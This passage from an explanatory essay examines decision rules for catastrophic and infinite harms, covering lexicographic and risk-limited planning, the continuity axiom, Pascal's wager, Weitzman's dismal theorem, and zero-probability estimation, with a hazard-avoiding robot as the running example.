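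The bridge is risk-free, so the sign-only rule would require the same walk. But an agent without a risk-free option can face equally lopsided choices. In another of Freire and Delgado's examples, one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. An agent following the lexicographic criterion would choose the first, even if it cost a billion.

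Someone who really thinks failure is infinitely bad should accept these results, but a designer who used the criterion only to break the tie at −∞ may not have intended them. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where one goal cannot be traded for another, and that such cases may be uncommon. The next section discusses whether anyone could reasonably think failure is infinitely bad.

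Freire and Delgado's alternative is to limit how much costs can matter. They give an outcome the utility u(C), which falls as the total cost C rises but always stays between a fixed minimum and maximum, and add a bonus K if the agent reaches its goal. If u ranges from 0 to 1, the agent will accept a lower probability of success P′ in place of P only if

P′ / P > K / (1 + K)

With K at 1, the agent might give up as much as half its chance of success to save costs. With K at 99, it would never give up more than 1 per cent of that chance, however much it could save. With K above 89, it would always choose the 0.90 policy over the 0.89 one. The designer can therefore set K without knowing the details of the problem, which isn't possible with D. But the best action can depend on how much the agent has already spent, so the planner has to track that too.

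### Setting a limit on the risk

The agent can also choose an acceptable probability of failure and then look for the most efficient policy within that limit. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) proposes this for robots that have to avoid obstacles, because policies that minimise risk first can be too conservative.

A limit can reduce the need for precision. If the limit is 0.01, the robot can accept both the route with a risk of 0.0010 and the one with a risk of 0.0011 without finding out which is safer. It needs precise estimates only for risks close to 0.01. If the designer sets the limit at the lowest risk the robot can achieve, the rule becomes the lexicographic criterion again.

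When an agent's risk is limited, its best policy may be to choose between options at random. Suppose a robot's limit is 0.01, one route costs 30 with a risk of 0.002, and another costs 10 with a risk of 0.02. The second route alone exceeds the limit, but if the robot picks it at random with probability 4/9, and otherwise takes the first, its overall risk is exactly 0.01 and its average cost is about 21. That is less than the cost of always taking the first route, but the robot sometimes knowingly takes a route with twice the permitted risk.

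Risk limits also violate independence, as Shakerinava and colleagues note. Suppose the robot prefers a cheap route with a risk of 0.005 to a more expensive one with no risk, since both are within the limit. If a coin toss will decide whether it makes this trip or an errand with a risk of 0.016, planning to take the cheap route brings the overall risk to 0.0105. That is over the limit, so the robot has to plan on the more expensive route. The possible errand has changed its choice of route, even though it will never make both trips.

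In Roche and colleagues' method, the operator sets a minimum probability of success, and the planner minimises the average cost of successful attempts only. They give the example of drones sent to fight a wildfire. A drone that crashes after ten seconds has done nothing to put out the fire, so its short flight shouldn't lower the average cost.

Averaging flight time over only the drones that arrive removes the planner's incentive to crash drones early in a flight, but it can reward crashing the slow ones. Suppose every drone would arrive safely, half in 20 minutes and half, delayed by headwinds, in 60, for an average of 40 minutes. If the operator requires a success rate of only 50 per cent, the planner can cut the average to 20 minutes by crashing every delayed drone. The operator should set the required success rate as high as the mission needs, because only that requirement keeps the planner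 from crashing delayed drones.

A related method uses an ordinary utility function instead of a constraint. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) derives a formula for a reward large enough to guarantee the success rate the operator asks for. In tests on two standard problems, this method had a much lower expected cost than a conservative lexicographic one.

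If every option exceeds the risk limit, the robot needs a second rule, such as choosing the option with the lowest risk. The limit must also depend on how many trips the robot will make, because small risks add up. To keep its total risk below 1 per cent over 1,000 trips, the robot would need a limit of about one in 100,000 per trip.

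## Is it reasonable to give any harm an infinite cost?

Standard expected utility theory rules out infinite costs through the continuity axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's postulates. An agent can give up the axiom without contradicting itself, so the question is whether any harm is bad enough to justify that.

### What the continuity axiom rules out

Recall that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. If the gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and the agent maximises expected utility, then

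u(B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C)

Solving for u(C) gives

u(C) = [u(B) − p × u(A)] / (1 − p)

Since p is below 1, this is finite whenever u(A) and u(B) are, so C cannot be infinitely bad.

For the robot, let A be crossing a clear passage (utility 0), B taking the detour (utility −c), and C meeting the hazard (utility −L). The equation then gives 1 − p = c/L, which is the threshold probability p*. For this decision, continuity means that p* is above zero, so some chance of the hazard is small enough to accept.

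Many people doubt that continuity holds for every harm. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes someone with a very good life who could gamble it for a marginally better one, at some risk of death. In another example, a thriving society could gain one extra minute of happy life for one person, at some risk of human extinction. Someone who worries about extinction might refuse that gamble however small the risk. For such cases, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule that also violates continuity.

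On the other side, Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including continuity. These arguments are meant to show that an agent that breaks an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

### Crossing the street for $10

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defends continuity with an everyday example. Many people think they would not accept any probability of death, however small, for $10, yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though a car could kill them on the way.

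The engineer Ronald Howard proposed measuring risks this small in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts running a marathon at seven micromorts, and Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, put a general anaesthetic at about ten.

Governments attach a price to such risks when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for. The US Department of Transportation uses a "value of a statistical life" of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This isn't the price of any particular person's life. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid one micromort, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, the risk of a marathon costs a runner about $99. The threshold for picking up the bill is

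p* = 10 / 14,200,000

or about 0.7 micromorts. Someone with these values should go back for the $10 if crossing the street is less dangerous than that.

Most people would refuse any amount of money for certain death, but this doesn't show that they regard death as infinitely bad, because money is of little use to someone about to die. Continuity requires only that they would accept a small enough chance of death for some benefit, which they do whenever they travel for pleasure.

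Stefánsson replies that people who take such risks may not be thinking about them, and that even if they are, their choice doesn't make refusing irrational. Both points are fair, but they defend an agent who would leave the money in the road to avoid the risk of death. Few people who call their own death infinitely bad live like that.

### How much would you pay to avoid an electric shock?

People's reactions to small probabilities are not always a good guide to how much they fear an outcome. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of something unpleasant. For losing $20, the median answer was $1 at 1 per cent and $18 at 99 per cent. For a short, painful but harmless electric shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

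The price people would pay to avoid a shock rose only from $7 to $10 when the chance of it rose from 1 to 99 per cent. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. It resembles the sign-only rule, since people seem to react to the possibility of a shock and largely ignore how probable it is. But someone who would pay only $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock doesn't think the shock is infinitely bad, so people can neglect probability even when their values don't justify it.

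Later results are mixed. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov reported in 2010 that people tend to be less sensitive to probability when an outcome isn't money. The cause may therefore be that it is hard to combine a number with something that has no price, rather than fear in particular. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, repeated a related experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. It did not reproduce the original effect. These experiments are evidence about how people behave, not about whether it is ever rational to ignore the size of a probability.

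### One small step at a time

Stefánsson has a stronger argument for continuity, which doesn't rely on how people behave. It applies to agents who want as much as possible of something that can come in small amounts, such as income.

Suppose someone has a lifetime income of $100,000 a year. They would presumably accept some small risk of dropping to $99,999 for a good enough chance of rising to $100,001. If the bad outcome becomes one dollar worse, a slightly better chance of the good outcome should make up for it. The same should hold for each further dollar, so after about 100,000 steps, the person is risking an income of zero for one extra dollar a year. The probability of ruin may be extremely small by then, but it is still positive.

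The person can avoid this conclusion only by picking a step at which one more dollar makes the outcome catastrophic, so that no improvement in the odds can compensate for it. It is hard to believe that any single dollar matters that much.

Stefánsson shows that an agent can consistently accept small trade-offs among ordinary outcomes but refuse them once an outcome counts as catastrophic. Such an agent might still accept some risk of catastrophe for a large enough improvement. Stefánsson thinks that refusing every such risk, however large the improvement, is too extreme.

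It is hard to draw the line at death, even though a person is either alive or dead, because everyone dies eventually and a fatal accident takes away time. A life could be shortened by one day, then another, until it ends tonight, and no particular day clearly makes the loss infinite. Extinction could likewise come earlier, one year at a time. An eternity of suffering is different, because adding one year at a time to a finite period never makes it eternal. If any harm has an infinite cost, eternal suffering is the most plausible candidate.

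### Pascal's wager and the other gods

The stake in Pascal's wager, the classic argument for acting on a possibility alone, is also eternity. Pascal set out the argument in the *Pensées*, his posthumously published notes. He held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but everyone has to bet one way or the other, because living without a decision amounts to betting against God.

Pascal built up the stakes in stages. If a fair coin toss offered two lives to someone who staked one, it would be reasonable to play, and if it offered three, it would be foolish not to. An infinitely long and happy life would be worth the stake even if the odds were much worse than even. A modern version of the decision looks like this, where c is the cost of a religious life:

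| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | +∞ | −c |
| Do not believe | −∞ | 0 |

If God's existence has any positive probability, believing has an expected utility of +∞ and not believing has an expected utility of −∞, whatever the exact probability is.

The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager is older than Hájek's objection that almost any other action also has some chance of leading to belief. The philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way as Pascal. There might also be a jealous god who punishes anyone who believes in Pascal's God. If this jealous god has any positive probability of existing, believing in Pascal's God could lead to an infinite reward or an infinite punishment, so its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

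Pascal answered that people who raise this objection should study the other religions in detail, and that they would find them unconvincing. This is a sensible way to compare ordinary hypotheses, but with infinite stakes, evidence against a rival god helps only if it brings that god's probability to exactly zero. Making the rival a million times less likely than Pascal's God changes nothing, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite.

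The wager therefore works only if just one of the options could lead to the infinite harm. The robot's original problem met that condition because the other option was a detour that could not destroy the robot.

### When precaution could also cause a catastrophe

Few large policy decisions meet that condition. In *Pascal and decision theory* (2006), Jon Elster imagines a plausible model of the atmosphere in which global warming leads to human extinction unless people burn far less fossil fuel. Since no finite gain could outweigh extinction, it seems that they should cut back drastically, however small the probability of extinction. Elster calls this conclusion too quick, because a plausible model of society might support the opposite conclusion.

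The philosopher Neil Manson describes how drastic cuts in emissions could cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power, which could start a nuclear war. This is unlikely but possible. If extinction has an infinite cost, even a small chance of it has an infinite expected cost, so cutting emissions and not cutting them are equally bad.

Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the case for precaution is stronger if the loss is enormous but finite. Suppose extinction is a loss of one billion units, and its probability is 0.01 with high emissions and 0.0001 with emissions cuts. The expected loss from extinction is then 10 million units with high emissions and 100,000 with cuts, so the cuts are worthwhile if they cause other losses of less than 9.9 million. Because the loss from extinction is finite, the agent can take into account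 that high emissions make it a hundred times more likely.

Rendall uses this argument to defend a rule from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that when humanity's survival is at stake, well-grounded possibilities of disaster should count for more than equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall thinks governments should rule out gambles with humanity's survival without doing a full calculation each time, because the calculation would nearly always favor refusing the gamble, and a firm rule makes it harder to take such gambles lightly.

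A rule like this could forbid almost anything. Rendall discusses a worry, adapted from another of Elster's examples, that television signals might attract aliens who would destroy the Earth. The aliens might instead save it from some other threat, but the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. Rendall would restrict the rule to a few apocalyptic risks, such as climate change and nuclear war, where the mechanism is well understood and there is good reason to think that one course of action is more dangerous than the other. This restriction makes the rule usable, but someone must then judge how probable each danger is before applying it.

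Rendall still takes small probabilities seriously. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicist Arthur Compton considered the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Rendall thinks Compton's concern was reasonable even if the chance was only about three in a million.

### An infinite expected loss without an infinite harm

An agent's expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a loss of 2 has probability 1/2, a loss of 4 has probability 1/4, a loss of 8 has probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. This is the St Petersburg game with losses in place of prizes. If the same losses instead have probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the expected loss is 3.

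The first distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the uncertainty about climate change could also have a fat tail. His review of 22 studies suggested a small but significant chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming. Nobody has observed the effects of that much warming, so economists have to use limited data to estimate the expected damage and how widely it could vary. If they allow for the possibility that they have underestimated the variation, extreme damage becomes much more probable than it would be under a normal bell curve.

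In a simplified version of Weitzman's argument, z measures the fall in consumption on a logarithmic scale, so each increase of 1 in z divides consumption by about 2.7. With a fat tail, the probability density of z falls in proportion to 1/z^k, for some fixed k. But under a standard utility function, the loss of welfare grows in proportion to e^(az), for some positive a, because it becomes more and more terrible to lose what remains as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is a sum of terms in proportion to

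e^(az) / z^k

An exponential eventually outgrows any fixed power, so the sum is infinite. Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. Strictly, the theorem is that there is no limit to how much consumption people today should give up to provide one more unit in such a future.

The dismal theorem makes the agent's probabilities for extreme losses more important, so it does not bring back the sign-only rule when every possible harm is finite. The two distributions above have exactly the same possible losses, but one gives an infinite expected loss and the other gives 3. An agent that knew only which losses were possible could not tell them apart.

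A limit on the size of losses also makes the expected loss finite. If no loss in the first distribution can exceed 2^20, or about a million, the expected loss is 21. In Weitzman's model, the answer depends much more on where the limit is, because the loss of welfare grows so fast.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. As Rendall recounts, he also argued that a climate catastrophe on this scale would require several improbable things at once. The climate would have to be unusually sensitive to emissions, warming would have to be unusually damaging, and scientists and governments would have to stay complacent as the danger signs accumulated. He warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad possibilities.

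Weitzman answered with an example about insurance. One adviser tells a homeowner that fire insurance is unnecessary, and an equally credible one says that it is essential. The homeowner shouldn't just toss a coin, because it is much worse to be wrong about a fire than about a premium. Rendall adds some figures. Suppose the first adviser puts the chance of a fire at one in 10,000 a year and the second puts it at one in 1,000. Full cover costs an extra $200 and would be worth an extra $500,000 after a fire. A homeowner who is 60 per cent confident in the first adviser should use a probability of

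0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046

The extra cover is then worth $230, so the homeowner should buy it even though the first adviser is probably right. With 70 per cent confidence in the first adviser, the cover would be worth only $185, so the homeowner should not buy it.

Rendall reads Weitzman as claiming only that a catastrophe could be so bad that even a small chance of it would dominate the decision. That is much easier to defend than the claim that a catastrophe would be infinitely bad, but the agent still has to estimate probabilities.

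### Can a precautionary rule allow some trade-offs?

Many supporters of the precautionary principle want to give catastrophes special weight without making their cost infinite, so that they can still accept very small risks in return for large benefits. Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that two natural ways of doing this lead to problems. The proofs need only a ranking of outcomes by likelihood, but numbers make them easier to follow.

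One way is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose a government always prefers the safer of two policies if their probabilities of catastrophe differ by at least 0.01, and otherwise lets large benefits decide. Three policies have these features:

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Ordinary benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | Modest |
| B | 0.016 | Large |
| C | 0.022 | Enormous |

The government prefers B to A and C to B, because the options in each pair differ by only 0.006. But A and C differ by 0.012, so it prefers A to C. Its preferences are circular, which violates transitivity.

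The other way is to set a limit and ignore risks below it. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and a regulator is considering 20 farm chemicals, each with an independent 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each chemical is acceptable by itself, but together they carry a risk of about 0.02, so the regulator would have to reject the full set after approving every item in it. To avoid this, the regulator would have to consider all the chemicals that anyone might ever want to use at once, which Stefánsson points out is not feasible.

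An agent can avoid both problems by following a lexicographic rule, which forbids any increase in the risk of catastrophe for the sake of ordinary benefits. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to discuss seriously. As an example of the trade-offs people accept, he notes that most people who have heard of the catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence still support research on it because of benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses.

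An agent can also avoid the problem by giving catastrophe a large finite cost, L. If each chemical's benefit is greater than 0.001 × L, the benefit of all 20 is greater than their combined expected loss, so the regulator can safely approve them one at a time. Stefánsson's results are therefore a problem mainly for rules that fall between giving catastrophe an infinite cost and giving it a finite one.

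### Reckless or timid?

Even if every harm has a finite cost, there may or may not be an upper limit on how bad things can be. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that both possibilities have strange consequences.

The main example in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" concerns gains. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth accepting. But after 50,000 exchanges, your ticket for 10^50,000 years has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

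You have three ways out, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unattractive:

- Recklessness: you accept that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite gain is better than any finite gain you could have for certain.
- Timidity: at some point you refuse a slightly smaller probability of a gain, however much larger the gain becomes.
- Non-transitivity: you prefer each ticket to the one before, but you don't prefer the last to the first.

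A negatively reckless agent would accept any finite amount of certain suffering to avoid a tiny probability of a sufficiently larger amount. An agent that maximises expected utility is negatively reckless if and only if it puts no upper limit on costs.

If costs have an upper limit, the robot is negatively timid. Once p is small enough, it should go in to avoid the detour, however great the possible harm.

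A limit also has odd effects when the probabilities are not small. In a 2020 draft of their paper, Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10^10 people suffering for a year is already close to the limit. Two options depend on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10^10 people suffer for a year | One person has an enjoyable day |
| Second option | 10^80 people suffer for a year | One person has two enjoyable days |

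The extra suffering hardly counts, so the second option ranks higher. Beckstead and Thomas see little reason to think that suffering matters less the more of it there is.

Recklessness has a different problem when the expected loss is infinite but every possible loss is finite, as in the first distribution above. A reckless agent would rather accept any one of those losses for certain than take the gamble, even though the gamble can only result in one of them.

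### Infinity obsession

Recklessness about finite outcomes also leads to the view that an infinite outcome should dominate every decision. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. An infinity-obsessed agent prefers any positive probability of an infinite gain to any guaranteed finite gain.

We can apply their argument to harms. Take any finite loss x and any positive probability p. A negatively reckless agent thinks there is some finite harm y so bad that a chance p of y is worse than losing x for certain. An infinite harm is worse than y, so a chance p of it is at least as bad as a chance p of y. The agent should therefore accept any finite loss to avoid any positive probability of the infinite harm.

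The argument for the sign-only rule assumes that finite harms have no upper limit, that preferences are transitive, and that an infinite harm would be worse than any finite one. It doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Someone who accepts these assumptions can reasonably give an infinite cost to endless suffering, but the argument doesn't extend to death or extinction if the loss is finite.

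How much a reckless agent will give up to avoid a particular finite harm still depends on the harm's probability, so the agent can stop guarding against that harm if evidence shows it is unlikely enough. An infinity-obsessed agent will stop only if the evidence brings the probability to zero. Beckstead and Thomas think it would be irrational to assign zero probability to all the infinite outcomes that physicists, futurists and theologians have described. If they are right, an infinity-obsessed agent may never have a risk-free option, so it would have to compare how large the risks are.

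In ordinary decisions, the probabilities of an infinite outcome may cancel out. Someone choosing between cake and ice cream has no more reason to expect an infinite outcome from one than from the other. But if one probability were even slightly higher, the difference would outweigh every finite consideration, including which dessert tasted better.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) by rejecting the demand for a general rule. He regards decision theory as a tool that people can stop using when the values become huge, just as they managed without it for most of history. A person can reasonably do this, but someone who programs a robot still has to specify what it should do in those cases.

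Beckstead and Thomas describe a future civilisation that is nearly certain, and right, that no one can achieve infinite good. It can spend its resources on a finite utopia or on research into infinite value. If its members are infinity-obsessed, they will spend almost everything on the research. Each failure will make them more certain that the research is hopeless, but they will continue unless the probability of success reaches exactly zero, which it may never do.

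## Can an agent tell an impossible hazard from one it has never seen?

An agent that follows the sign-only rule has to recognise when a probability is zero. If it estimates probabilities by counting cases, it will often get zero, but as Schomaker warned, this may only mean that the agent has seen too few cases.

Suppose the robot has records of 40 tiled passages, none of which had a shaft. It estimates the probability of a shaft in a tiled passage as 0/40, or zero, so the sign-only rule allows it to enter. It would have made the same estimate from a single record of a tiled passage without a shaft.

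A gap in the data can also make an agent disregard a warning. Suppose the robot has records of 20 shafts, none of them in a carpeted passage, and therefore estimates the probability of carpet given a shaft as zero. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a shaft is then zero in every carpeted passage, even if the sensor reads "hazard" a hundred times in a row.

Engineers usually avoid such zeros by smoothing, which gives a small probability to events that haven't occurred yet. One of the oldest methods, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, adds two imaginary passages to the records, one with a shaft and one without. After n passages without a shaft, the estimated probability that the next one has a shaft is 1/(n + 2). After 40, it is 1/42, or about 0.024.

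Smoothing works well when the loss is finite. With c at 10 and L at 1,000, the threshold is 0.01, and the robot can start using tiled passages once it has 99 clean records. If the loss is infinite, the robot can never start, because even a million clean records only bring the estimate down to about one in a million, which is still positive.

Schomaker instead objects that smoothing also raises probabilities that are correctly zero. A passage on solid rock gets a default probability of containing a shaft, so the robot takes an unnecessary detour.

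So with an infinite loss, the amount of evidence doesn't change the robot's choice. It either enters after one clean record or stays out even after a million.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose each trial carries the same probability p of harm, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without harm is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be, and statisticians often set an upper bound at the value of p that would make a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

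(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and describes how drug regulators use it. If 1,500 people take a new drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its frequency is 1 in 500.

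When L was one billion, the robot's threshold was one in 100 million. To get the upper bound that low from experience alone, the robot would need records of about 300 million trials without a catastrophe.

Driverless cars face a similar target. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure a true rate of 1.09 to within 20 per cent, the same cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

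*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo has covered 271 million miles without a driver. If no one had died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would still be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, not zero.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the "95 per cent" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5 per cent. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the bound. Suppose a fire door either never fails or fails one time in 80, and an engineer starts out 99 per cent sure that it is the kind that fails. After 300 clean trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the engineer should still think it 69 per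 cent likely that the door fails one time in 80, a rate above that bound.

A long record without failures can bring the engineer close to certainty that the door never fails, but not all the way. Suppose some software has a 10 per cent chance of being faultless, and otherwise has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on each use. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the probability that it is faultless is above 99.9 per cent. The probability that it fails on the next use is about one in 2.5 million, and further uses without a failure lower that probability but never make it zero.

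Real records usually provide weaker evidence than these calculations assume. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car should carry on or intervene. Successive decisions can depend on one another, so 50,000 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent trials. The log may also omit the type of each mistake, so four mistakes could be four false alarms or four missed dangers. They find that even a cautious reading of such a log can make the software look much safer than it is.

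Precautions also hide evidence. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary.

Counting can show that a hazard is absent if the count covers every case. If the building has only 40 passages, and someone checks them all with a method that never misses a shaft and finds none, the building has no shafts. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries in a city. If nobody reports a burglary, that is stronger evidence that there were none when 99 per cent of residents have answered than when 10 per cent have.

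When only some cases have been observed, the rule of three gives the same upper bound for a harm that can't happen as for one that hasn't happened yet. In a trial with 300 patients, that bound is 1 in 100 both for a rash that no patient happened to get and for a side effect the drug cannot cause. To tell them apart, a doctor has to know something about how the drug works.

### Starting from zero

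The robot could instead start with a prior of zero, as it did when its floor plan showed that the passage lay on solid rock. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no number of sensor readings can then raise the probability above zero.

If the prior is one in a million, eight "hazard" readings in a row from the sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time raise the probability to just over one half. If the prior is zero, no number of readings will raise it. The robot will then drive into the shaft if the floor plan was out of date, even if its sensor reads "hazard" all the way.

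The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter asking the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a probability of perhaps one in a million, because someone who gave it 0 would not change their mind even if astronauts came home with samples of the cheese.

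Cromwell's rule is good advice for an agent that wants to learn, but it leaves the robot without a risk-free option.

### Can something possible have probability zero?

A broader version of this demand, which philosophers call regularity, requires a rational agent to give positive probability to everything that is possible as far as the agent knows. If regularity held, an agent would assign zero probability only to events it could rule out, so the sign-only rule would never permit an action that might be catastrophic.

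The radium atom was one counterexample, and the usual one is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, asks for the probability that the centre of the dart lands exactly on the vertical line that divides the board in half. The probability that it lands in a strip around the line is at most 1/100 if the strip is one hundredth as wide as the board, and at most 1/1,000,000 if it is one millionth as wide. The line lies inside every such strip, so its probability is smaller than any positive real number, yet the dart could still land there. Wherever the dart lands, it hits a point with probability zero, and *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* remarks that on the standard theory such events happen all the time.

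Supporters of regularity reply that an agent that assigns a possibility probability zero could never learn that it is true. Easwaran answers that evidence can raise a probability from zero if the evidence also had probability zero. For example, someone who learns that the dart hit the centre line can raise the probability that it hit the line's upper half from zero to one half. This requires a theory in which conditional probabilities are basic, because the ordinary formula would divide by zero. Easwaran's answer doesn't help the robot, whose sensor sometimes gives false alarms. A "hazard" reading therefore has positive probability and can't raise the probability of a hazard from zero.

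A second argument for regularity is about betting. An agent that gives an event a probability of zero should be willing to promise a payment if it happens and charge nothing for the promise, even though the agent could only lose by this. Hájek's *Staying Regular?* gives the reverse case, a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on one exact point. The ticket's expected value is zero, the same as having no ticket, but Hájek thinks having it is clearly better. Hájek rejects regularity and concludes that expected utility theory needs revising. Easwaran's solution is to let the agent break ties in expected value by looking at what could happen.

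A tie-breaker is not enough when the harm is infinite. The philosopher Timothy Williamson imagines someone who is certain of a claim and is offered a penny to accept torture if it turns out to be false. Easwaran thinks the example proves too much, because most people would also refuse if they were only very nearly certain. But an agent that treats torture as infinitely bad should refuse the penny at every positive probability of torture and accept it at a probability of zero. It should therefore take the penny and agree to be tortured if the dart hits the centre line exactly, which has probability zero. The tie-breaker doesn't apply, because the penny makes accepting better than refusing.

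David Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity by giving events like these infinitesimal probabilities instead of zero. Williamson objected that an endless run of heads would still have a probability of zero. A run that starts with the first toss seems exactly as likely as one that starts with the second, but it needs one more head, so it should also be half as likely. Both can be true only if the probability is zero, since zero is the only number that equals half of itself. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that the two runs are not equally likely in a theory with infinitesimals.

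*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* makes a similar objection with a dartboard. A spoke runs from the centre to the edge, another lies one radian further round, and so on without end. No two spokes coincide, because a full turn is an irrational number of radians. Rotating the pattern by one radian moves each spoke to the place of the next, so the rotated pattern is the old one without its first spoke. Regularity therefore requires the dart to be slightly less likely to hit the rotated pattern, even if the thrower has no control over the dart and the board looks the same from every side.

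Pruss (2021) notes in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that endless coin tosses and perfectly continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, although some other cases do. The robot is unlikely to meet either. A shaft has width, and a dart thrown at random has a positive chance of landing on anything with width. If the robot gives a shaft a probability of zero, it does so because of an assumption or a lack of data.

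### Noise without a limit

Some models have the opposite problem and contain no zeros at all. Engineers often describe a robot's steering errors with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The curve gets very low far from the centre but never touches zero. Suppose the robot drives past an open shaft, and its sideways error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres:

| Distance from the shaft | Probability of straying that far towards it |
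|---|---|
| 0.3 metres | 0.001 |
| 0.5 metres | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 metre | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 3 metres | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸ |

All four probabilities are positive, so the sign-only rule forbids all four routes, as well as a detour a kilometre away. If the sensor's errors also follow a normal distribution, every reading is possible in every state, so the robot can never reduce any state's probability to zero. The sign-only rule then forbids every action and can't help the robot choose between them.

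A bell curve assigns some probability to the robot being thrown a kilometre sideways, which no motor could do. The curve is a convenient description of ordinary errors, but nobody has tested it at 30 standard deviations. A designer can replace it with a distribution that stops at some maximum error. For example, if the robot can't move faster than one metre per second and corrects its position ten times a second, it can't drift more than 10 centimetres between corrections. The probability of falling in from one metre away is then exactly zero. That conclusion depends on the motor's top speed, which no number of clean trips could have established, and it is only as reliable as the brakes and the position checks.

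### Zeros made by rounding

A computer can also turn a positive probability into zero. Most programs store numbers in double precision, a format whose smallest positive value is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. When a result is much smaller than that, the computer stores it as zero, which programmers call underflow.

The usual cause is multiplying many probabilities together. Schomaker mentions bioinformatics problems with 20,000 features, where a program may multiply one probability for each feature. If each probability is 0.96, the product is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵⁵, which the computer stores as zero.

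Suppose the robot compares two hypotheses in this way, and each feature has a probability of 0.96 if there is a shaft and 0.959 if there isn't. Over 20,000 features, the evidence favours a shaft by about a billion to one. But both products underflow to zero, so the program divides zero by zero. If the program treats the result as "no evidence of a shaft", the robot goes in.

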